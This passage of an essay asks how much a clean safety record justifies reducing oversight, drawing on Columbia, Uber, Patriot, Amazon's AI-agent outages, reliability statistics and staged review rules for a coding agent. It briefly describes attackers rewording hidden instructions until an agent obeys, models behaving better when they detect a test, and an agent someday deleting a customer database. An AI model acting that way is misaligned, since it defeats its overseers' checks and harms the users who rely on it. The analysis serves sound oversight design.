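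Tight budgets also drove the cuts, and the Shuttle's record made them look safe. Warwick reported that the Shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40% during the 1990s. In 1995, NASA's safety panel objected that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps." In 1999, after several close calls, another review team warned that the program was using earlier success to justify accepting more risk.

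Yet the old checks probably would not have saved Columbia. Foam had struck Shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had begun to accept the strikes long before the cuts of the 1990s. Each safe return made the strikes look less dangerous, as in the near-miss studies, and managers began treating them as a maintenance problem.

Launch videos clearly showed that foam had hit Columbia, so detection was not the main failure either. A team of engineers tried to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers decided they didn't need them. More inspectors on the ground would not have changed that decision, though an independent safety office with real authority might have. NASA lacked such an office even before the cuts, so restoring 1993 staffing levels would not have fixed the problem. The Challenger commission had recommended one, but the office NASA created never had direct authority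 over safety work across the agency.

NASA also recognized some of the danger before the accident. By early 2000 it had concluded that the staff cuts had gone too far, stopped them, and announced that it would hire several hundred people.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on a phone.

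Uber had clearly reduced its scrutiny. Each test car used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to follow the car's planned path on a laptop and note unusual events. In the fall of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

Uber told investigators that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking easier. It did not cite a good safety record as a reason for the change. The tablet replaced part of the second operator's job, but it couldn't detect hazards or operator distraction, and it gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road.

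Success may still have contributed to the operator's inattention. The NTSB called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

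A second person in the car would probably have helped, mainly by making it much harder for the operator to watch television on duty. The operator looked down for nearly a third of the trip, at one point for 26.5 seconds without a break. A colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed this, and might also have seen Herzberg.

Uber could also check on operators through video cameras in the cars, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. These occasional reviews had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and Uber had given the operator a performance award a few months earlier.

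When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking on during self-driving, after previously switching it off because of possible radar interference. Because Uber made so many changes at once, no one could tell from later results how much the second operator contributed.

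People who know a system's limits well can also become complacent. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had been testing the company's Autopilot in 2016. McNeill admitted missing highway exits while "immersed in emails or calls." Within weeks, a driver who had been watching a movie died in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot.

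### Two ways to supervise a missile system

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air defense systems that can identify a threat and fire at it without human input. Kahn and colleagues explain that the two services have supervised them very differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and trained its operators largely through repetitive drills. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify each target, and its training materials warn that parts of the system may malfunction.

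During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot units made only 11 launches. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the mistaken target.

Kahn and colleagues think operators trusted the Patriot missile system too much because of Army doctrine, their training, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. But the Army's written reason for choosing automatic mode was that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. There is also no clear evidence that the Army had once supervised Patriot more closely. The human check may have been weak from the start. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes a system whose designers automated every function they could and left the operators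 to monitor the result.

Patriot's record was also less impressive than its reputation. *Machine Failing* (2024) cites a Patriot battery's failure to stop a Scud missile during the 1991 war. It attributes such accidents partly to how militaries buy software, because operators often can comment only when it is too late to change the basic design. The think tank CNAS (2017) similarly attributes the 2003 shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. If that is right, paying closer attention to a confusing display would have been only a partial remedy.

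The Navy's approach failed too. In 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as military and descending. Trusting the system more might have saved those lives. More human control does not always mean better scrutiny, especially when people must decide under extreme stress.

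### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI incidents are harder to judge because companies seldom publish the records that a crash investigator would obtain. Amazon's are the best example, since the company disputes much of what the press has reported.

In December 2025, an incident disrupted a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their costs. The Stack reports that a senior employee told the Financial Times there had been two small outages, and that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention." Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. It attributes the December incident to "user error, not AI error," according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, and says it added numerous safeguards afterward. The newsletter Last Week in AWS says one remedy was mandatory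 peer review of AI-generated changes to live systems, and complains that Amazon had laid off thousands of the people needed to do it.

Amazon's shopping site then had several outages in early 2026, including one that lasted nearly six hours. A Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, cited an internal briefing note that required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quoted the briefing as describing a "trend of incidents" linked to such changes.

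Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes. By Amazon's account, only one of the outages involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

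The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages. Fortune (2026) reports that the earlier version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion might have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing fact. The note on approvals could have described a plan that Amazon never carried out.

Neither account includes how closely Amazon reviewed AI-assisted changes a year earlier, so we can't tell whether scrutiny had fallen. There is also no record that Amazon relaxed its checks because the tools had worked well. A senior engineer might have recognized the outdated advice, but a rule about approving changes would help only if the mistake was a change that needed approval. If Amazon did add a review requirement, then scrutiny rose after a failure.

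Even less is certain about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports have cited over-reliance on AI, while the software company Palantir disputes that it was at fault. Until official findings establish what happened, the strike should not count as evidence either way, because nobody outside the investigation can say whether officers checked targets less carefully than before, or whether confidence in the system was the reason.

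### Organizations that kept checking

Success does not always lead organizations to check less. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organizations that had kept strong independent checks through long periods of success.

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors on US Navy ships, kept its checks despite a record that could easily have justified cutting them. It had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The people responsible for technical safety remained independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Leaders asked for dissenting views, and if nobody dissented, management itself had to examine the decision critically. The program also recorded the reason for every technical requirement, which makes it harder for a later manager to remove a check without knowing why it exists.

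Naval Reactors added safety training while its record was clean. From 1996, it taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident so that they could learn from another organization's failure. The training was not a new check, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if success had made the organization complacent.

The Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies that submarines are safe from flooding, two months after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. A separate organization verifies that each submarine meets the requirements, and program managers can't change those requirements on their own. Forty years later, the Board found the program relatively immune to budget pressure.

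The third example was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The Board credits it with helping achieve a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The difference may be partly due to the rockets or the money spent on each launch, so it is not a good measure of verification's effect.

The closest AI example of checks growing with success comes from the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied. These projects came to review more of their agents' changes, but nobody measured whether the agents were doing well.

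### Why incident reports can mislead

When a company cuts its reviews and nothing bad happens, nobody writes an incident report. A collection of incident reports therefore makes such cuts look more dangerous than they are.

Suppose 1,000 companies use coding agents like the one in the running example, and all have a good first year. Then 900 cut their reviews and 100 don't. If the cuts make no difference and 2% of companies in each group have a serious incident, 18 incidents will happen at companies that cut reviews and two at companies that didn't. Someone who reads all 20 reports will find that 90% of the incidents followed a cut, and could easily blame the cuts.

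Now suppose that cutting reviews doubles the risk, from 2% to 4%. Companies that cut reviews will have 36 incidents and the others will have two, so about 95% of incidents will follow a cut. The reports look almost the same as before, even though the cuts now cause 18 incidents. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing how many companies cut their reviews without an incident.

The Space Shuttle flew 33 successful missions between the signing of the 1996 contract and the loss of Columbia. An investigator writing in 2002 could have described the reduced oversight as a successful reform. NASA's safety panel had reviewed the new arrangement in 1996 and found that it created no unacceptable risks. After the accident, the same cuts looked like warning signs. The danger may have been there all along, since a run of safe flights could not rule it out. But one accident does not prove that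 the cuts caused it.

Selection can also mislead in the other direction. The Board chose its three model organizations because they had done well. Other organizations may have had equally independent checks and still suffered accidents. The examples show that an organization can keep strong checks through decades of success, but not that the checks kept it safe.

Studying a whole industry, including the companies that never had a disaster, reduces the bias. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) followed the airline and trucking industries over ten years and ran a laboratory experiment. They found that more successful organizations were more likely to keep their old strategy after conditions changed radically, which hurt their performance.

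The study was about business strategy, so it is only indirect evidence about scrutiny. It suggests that a company with a reliable agent might keep its light checks even after the agent gets a major update or starts riskier work. But a company that had succeeded with strict checks might keep those for the same reason.

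## Judging what a clean record proves

Suppose the coding agent in the running example has submitted 60,000 changes in six months, and none has caused a serious failure, such as the loss of customers' data. Its managers want to review its changes less. A short calculation gives an upper limit on what such a record can prove, but the record usually proves less.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a change causes a serious failure. Assume for now that p is the same for every change and that changes succeed or fail independently of each other. One change then has a 1 − p chance of causing no serious failure, and n changes in a row have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the rate at which it would have only a 5% chance, we solve

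(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it when an operation has not yet led to a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without such a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

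For the coding agent, the bound is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. Rarer failures take much longer to rule out:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean changes needed | Time at 10,000 changes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 6 months |
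| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 25 years |

An agent that causes a disaster once in a million changes would get through 60,000 changes without one 94% of the time. A clean record of that length is therefore almost no evidence against a failure rate that could justify reviewing every change.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. If the company treated 1 in 20,000 as its best estimate for a $50 million disaster, it would expect to lose $2,500 on every change, so almost any review would seem worth its cost. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes this use of the rule and warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. The bound also covers only how often failures happen. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of agents that work in many steps, finds that a clean record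 limits the total risk only when combined with a model of what failures cost.

### Records earned under review

People read all 60,000 changes before merging them, so the clean record reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. If reviewers catch 60% of serious failures, only 40% reach customers, so the agent's own failure rate could be as high as 1/20,000 ÷ 0.40, or 1 in 8,000. If the company stops reviewing, the bound on failures that reach customers becomes 2.5 times higher, even though the agent hasn't changed.

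The better the reviewers are at catching failures, the less a clean record proves about the agent. If they catch 90% of serious failures, the agent's own failure rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000, and removing review would make the bound ten times worse. If they catch 60%, replacing them with an automated check that catches the same share would restore the bound of 1 in 20,000, but the company would have to measure the check's catch rate first.

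The company can learn more by recording which changes its reviewers reject. If they rejected six changes that would have caused serious failures, the agent produces such changes at a rate of at least about 1 in 10,000, and without review it would have caused six serious failures in six months. If they recorded every rejection correctly and none of the rejected changes would have caused a serious failure, the agent's own record is clean too, and the bound of 1 in 20,000 applies to the agent even without review.

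It can be hard to know what a rejected change would have done. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the same problem with a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to infer what would have happened otherwise from a model of the situation, and their answer depends on that model. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs with too little detail about failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to be cautious. A software company can test a rejected change more directly, by running it on an isolated copy of its systems and seeing what breaks.

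Self-driving test cars usually carry a safety driver, and companies report how often the driver takes over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that a fall in this number does not show that a car has become safer. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and sometimes neither the car nor the driver notices a danger and they escape it by luck. As the car improves, drivers may also become complacent and miss moments when they should take over. Judging companies by this number would also give them a reason to reduce takeovers instead of danger.

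### How much testing very high reliability takes

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI agents. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether testing could ever show that software was this reliable.

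Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an assessor had no opinion beforehand about how often it fails. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of it running for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Testers would have to run it without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had a 50% chance of lasting another billion. By the same formula, an agent with 60,000 clean changes has an 86% chance of getting through the next 10,000 without a serious failure.

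This formula is pessimistic because few assessors start out knowing nothing. But Littlewood and Strigini found that when an assessor starts with a strong belief in a program's reliability, the final confidence comes mostly from that belief. In their example, an assessor who can test a program for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if they essentially believed this already. They examined several possible grounds for such a belief and found them too weak. For example, if a development method has succeeded on all n previous products and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes out of eight.

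Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the limit on how reliable anyone can prove software to be depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. They say they did not mean their earlier paper to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as some readers thought. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt may then be whether those tests are realistic and would detect a failure.

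Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made a similar argument about self-driving cars. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the calculation behind the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do that. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Safety also becomes harder to show as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

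More common events are much easier to study. The same fleet would need about two months without an injury, or one month without a crash, to show that its rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also note that the test cars of the time almost always carried trained operators ready to take over, so their records, too, came from supervised driving.

A fleet of 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks. If 1,000 companies each merged 10,000 changes a month from the same coding agent, they would reach three million changes in nine days. The developer could then learn about failures too rare for any one customer to see, as long as customers reported them. But people in all those cars or companies would already be relying on the system while this evidence came in, and any disaster would happen to some of them.

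### Counting evidence from before the record began

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that Kalra and Paddock's conclusion holds if miles driven are the only evidence. But nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance, so Strigini thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Zhao and colleagues do this with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its safety goal. A range of more detailed beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. Suppose the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at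 least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

The coding agent can be assessed in the same way. Suppose it has no direct access to customer data, and the company is therefore 90% confident that it causes disasters at a rate of 1 in 10 million changes or less. In the least favorable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in a million. The agent would get through 60,000 changes without a disaster 99.4% of the time at the lower rate and 94.2% of the time at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the company's confidence after a clean record should be

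(0.90 × 0.994) ÷ (0.90 × 0.994 + 0.10 × 0.942) ≈ 90.5%

Six months of success have added half a percentage point to the company's confidence. Reaching 95% would take about 830,000 clean changes, or nearly seven years. That is much less than 25 years, but nearly all of the company's confidence comes from the restriction on the agent's access.

A company eager to save money may choose a convenient starting belief. Deliberate pessimism doesn't fully solve this problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative." Zhao and colleagues also warn that an assumption can be cautious for one question and optimistic for another. The company should therefore write down its evidence for the 90% and let someone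 with no stake in the savings challenge it.

An organization can use the same reasoning to work out how many tests it needs, given its tolerance for risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who initially thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs 915 clean trials if an unsafe model would cause harm once in 100 trials, but 92,097 if it would do so once in 10,000. Current testing practice can easily supply the smaller number but not the larger one.

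### When an old record stops applying

These calculations assume that the system and its work stay the same, which is rarely true of an AI agent. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if testers ran them on the same version of the software. If the company's agent gets a new model every three months, no version makes more than 30,000 changes, and the bound never falls below 1 in 10,000.

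Discarding the old record entirely would be wasteful if the new version is probably at least as good. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the record an assessor can keep. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million miles needed in the earlier example. The number of further clean miles that the new version needs depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
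|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did, because the assessor had strong evidence about the old version's design but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. Redoing the safety analysis for the new version could therefore greatly reduce the testing needed. A long run of improvements is not enough, because the latest update may have made the system worse.

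A clean record can count for less when the task changes, even if the model stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. In their example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 clean summer ones. Additional winter evidence helps less and less.

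An organization can avoid some of this difficulty by keeping a separate record for each kind of work, as *CUBICS* (2026) proposes for the situations a self-driving car encounters. If only 600 of the agent's 60,000 changes affected the payment system, the bound for payment changes is 3/600, or 1 in 200. If the company lets the agent delete databases for the first time, the agent has no record at that task.

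A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks if failures share a cause. Suppose the agent works in batches of 100 similar changes, and each batch is either entirely safe or entirely dangerous. The 60,000 changes then amount to only 600 independent trials, and the bound is again 1 in 200.

More clean results can reduce the confidence that an assessor can justify, according to Salako and Zhao (2022) in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Successes may come in long runs, because a system that often fails in unusual conditions can still work perfectly while conditions stay normal. As a clean run grows, this explanation can become more plausible relative to the possibility that the system rarely fails anywhere. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that an assessor who allows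 for this explanation becomes more confident at first but eventually loses confidence, while confidence under the usual calculation approaches certainty. This is the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs, not the most likely one, but it is a good reason to value a month of unfamiliar work more than another month of the same work.

Unnoticed failures raise the bound just as failures that reviewers catch do. If the company notices only half of the serious failures that get past review, the agent's own rate could be as high as 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 8,000. If it also replaced the model halfway through the six months and counts only the later changes, the bound becomes 1 in 2,000, ten times the original 1 in 20,000. Recent changes also deserve less weight, since their faults may not have had time to appear.

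A company can also mislead itself by choosing when to start counting. Suppose the agent causes a serious failure every two months on average. Any given six months then has only a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean six-month stretch over five years is about 80%. A manager who waits for such a stretch and then applies the rule of three will be far too confident.

The rule of three also works badly for attacks, because attackers do not choose their methods at random. Someone who hides instructions in a bug report can keep changing the wording until the agent obeys, then reuse the version that worked. Six months without such an attack provide almost no evidence of how the agent would respond to one.

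Deliberate tests provide better evidence, but a reported result of zero failures can be hard to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times. Neither number can be used directly as n in the rule of three. If a report gives 0% without the number of trials or a rounding rule, readers cannot be sure that there were no failures. A system that can recognize a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

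### What a record can support

A record is strong evidence about errors that are frequent and easy to see, on tasks that stay much the same. Suppose auditors carefully examine a random 1,000 of the agent's changes before review and find ten bad ones. The true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The company's reviews pay for themselves at any rate above 0.33%, so it should keep reviewing. If the auditors find no bad changes, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, just under the break-even rate, and the company has good evidence that reviewing everything for ordinary errors costs more than it saves. The agent produces 1,000 changes in about three days, so the company can repeat the audit whenever the model or the work changes.

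A record of small failures can also help estimate the chance of a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 3,000 sessions with an agent include 30 such kinds, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 30/3,000, or 1%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often testers look at the results. On records of coding-agent sessions, this bound was tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing. It does not predict how harmful a new kind of failure would be.

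Some disasters are too rare to appear in any feasible record. For these, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the rest of the system so that safety does not depend on nearly perfect software. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. The company in the running example could likewise assume that its agent will one day try to delete the customer database, and keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

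## Setting rules for checking less and checking more again

Separate safeguards can limit the damage from a rare disaster, but the company in the running example still has to decide how many of the agent's changes people will read. A switching rule sets in advance which results lower the amount of checking and which raise it. The timing matters because a manager who writes the rule after six good months can choose a standard those months already meet.

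### A procedure for reducing checks

The company should first sort the agent's actions by the worst harm each could plausibly cause and by how easily engineers could undo it. An agent may do very different kinds of work, so a single rule would be too strict for some of it and too lax for the rest.

| Kind of change | Worst plausible harm | Can engineers undo it? | How far review may fall |
|---|---|---|---|
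| Edits to documentation | Users follow a wrong instruction | Yes, in minutes | To a small random sample |
| Ordinary features | An outage of several hours | Usually, by reverting the change | In steps, to a random sample |
| Payment code | Customers pay the wrong amounts | Partly, through refunds | To half of changes |
| Deletion of customer data | Permanent loss | Only from a separate backup | Not at all |

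Next, the company writes down the evidence it needs before each cut in checking. For ordinary features, it might require a careful audit of 1,000 random changes that finds no bad ones. It might also require that reviewers still catch 60% of seeded errors, and that they have read 5,000 changes by the current version of the agent without finding a serious error. At that catch rate, reading 5,000 changes is equivalent to reading 3,000 perfectly, so by the rule of three the agent's rate of serious errors is probably below 1 in 1,000. That bound is far too weak for changes that could cost $50 million, so the company sorts the changes before it sets these requirements.

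The company then cuts review in steps, for example from every change to half, then to a fifth, then to one in 20. If each cut requires another 5,000 clean readings, the company waits half a month before the first cut, a month before the second and two and a half months before the third, because it reads fewer changes per month after each cut. The two middle stages cost about $165,000 more than going straight to one in 20, but they let the company see how each cut affects people's behavior. Engineers may give the agent harder tasks or stop testing its work themselves, and the company will notice the effects sooner if it is still reading half of the changes.

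At every stage, a random sample of the agent's changes should get the same careful review as before. If engineers choose what to check, they will pick the changes they already suspect and learn little about the others. The company should draw the sample after the agent has finished its work, so nobody directing the agent knows in advance which changes a reviewer will read.

The rule should also list events that restore checks and are hard to dispute, such as a serious error in the random sample, an emergency restoration of customer data, or a month in which reviewers catch fewer than half of 100 seeded errors. "A significant decline in quality" is a poor trigger because a team under pressure can call any decline insignificant.

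To restore checks, a company needs enough reviewers as well as a rule. In the running example, full review occupies about ten people, while 5% review takes half of one person's time. A company that has moved its other reviewers to new jobs cannot resume full review the next morning, but it can limit the agent to as many changes as the remaining reviewers can read, which would be about 2,000 a month for two people.

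Finally, a named person outside the product team must approve each cut in checking. The team saves time when checks are cut, so it has a reason to interpret the evidence in favor of cutting. The approver should see the audit results and the catch rate, not just a summary of them. Restoring checks should need no approval, so that any engineer who sees a problem can do it immediately.

### How long a small sample takes to reveal a problem

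Suppose the company has reached the last stage. Reviewers read 5% of the 10,000 monthly changes and catch 60% of the bad ones they read, so they catch 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of all bad changes. An update then raises the rate of serious errors to 0.1%, or ten a month. Reviewers now catch an average of 0.3 a month, so they find the first after about 3.3 months, when the agent has made about 33 serious errors. If they read 50% of changes, they would find the first after about ten days.

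| Share of changes reviewed | Serious errors caught | Average time to first catch | Serious errors made by then | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 3.3 months | 33 | $10,000 |
| 20% | 12% | 25 days | 8 | $40,000 |
| 50% | 30% | 10 days | 3 | $100,000 |
| 100% | 60% | 5 days | 2 | $200,000 |

The wait can be much longer than average. If reviewers check 5% of the work, there is a 16% chance that after six months they will have caught none of the 60 serious errors made in that time. The company may learn of the problem earlier from an outage or an angry customer, but it shouldn't count on that for errors that cause damage that isn't obvious.

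The company can shorten the delay without paying for more reviews. Suppose eight of the ten serious errors each month are among the 1,000 riskiest changes. If reviewers read a random 400 of those and a random 100 of the other 9,000, they will catch nearly two serious errors a month and find the first after about 16 days. They will rarely find anything in the 100 lower-risk changes, but reading them helps protect the company if the risk ranking is wrong.

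A sensitive trigger also has a drawback, because it can restore full review when the agent's performance hasn't changed. Suppose the agent normally makes one serious error a month, and a single caught error restores full review. A company that reads half of the changes will then return to full review about every three months. A company that reads 5% will do so about once in three years. The right trigger therefore depends on how much the company is reading.

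### How factories switch between levels of inspection

Manufacturers have dealt with this trade-off for decades through acceptance sampling. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. In an example from the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the inspector examines 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and accepts the batch if at most three of the 134 are defective. A batch with 1% defective items has a 97% chance of passing, and one with 5% has an 8% chance.

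The international standard ISO 2859-1 adds switching rules for a long series of batches. Inspection can be normal, reduced or tightened, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these thresholds:

| Switch | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails |
| Normal to tightened | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
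| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Five batches fail under tightened inspection |

An older American military standard required ten accepted batches in a row instead of a score, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*. A company that adopts the rules should take its thresholds from the current edition of the international standard, ISO (2026).

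The rules make reduced inspection slow to earn and easy to lose. ISO (1999) presents tightening as a protection for the consumer, and reduction as an incentive that a "responsible authority" may grant. The procedure above similarly requires a named approver for cutting checks but not for restoring them.

Skip-lot sampling, standardized in ISO 2859-3, lets some batches from a reliable supplier through without inspection. This suits an AI agent less well. If the company treated every 1,000 changes as a batch and checked every fourth batch, a bad update could affect three batches, or nine days' work, before anyone looked. Checking every batch but reading a quarter as many changes from each would take the same reviewing time and leave no batch unchecked.

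### Where the comparison with AI fails

A sampling plan assumes that inspectors recognize every defective item they examine. Reviewers in the running example miss 40% of bad changes, so under the textbook's plan, a batch with 5% bad changes would have about a 42% chance of passing instead of 8%. Reviewers would have to read about 220 changes instead of 134 to restore roughly the original protection. A company that borrows a plan from manufacturing without measuring its own catch rate may get much less protection than the tables indicate.

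Sampling also assumes that a batch is reasonably uniform. The textbook defines a batch as material accumulated "under conditions that are considered uniform for sampling purposes." A coding agent may correct a spelling mistake and rewrite a login system within the same hour, and its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. Sampling each kind of change separately solves the problem of mixed tasks, but not the problem of a replaced model.

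A factory can return a failed batch, or inspect every item in it, before anyone uses the goods. A software company can do the same with pull requests if it holds them until reviewers have checked the sample. But it can't do this with emails an agent has already sent or money it has already moved.

Acceptance sampling is useful partly because of its effect on manufacturers. According to ISO's 2026 edition, the system is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on them to maintain quality, since they lose money when customers refuse their goods. But an AI agent loses nothing when its change is rejected. Its developer has a reason to keep customers, but may not notice when one of them tightens its checks.

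The standard also tolerates an occasional poor batch. That is sensible for screws and for an agent's ordinary errors, but a sample of a few hundred changes could not keep out a disaster that happens once in a million.

### Utah's staged test of AI prescriptions

Utah is trying a staged reduction in checks on AI in medicine. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system evaluates photographs of adults with mild to moderate acne and prescribes topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that practicing medicine ordinarily requires a state license, but Utah can adjust its rules for a limited test.

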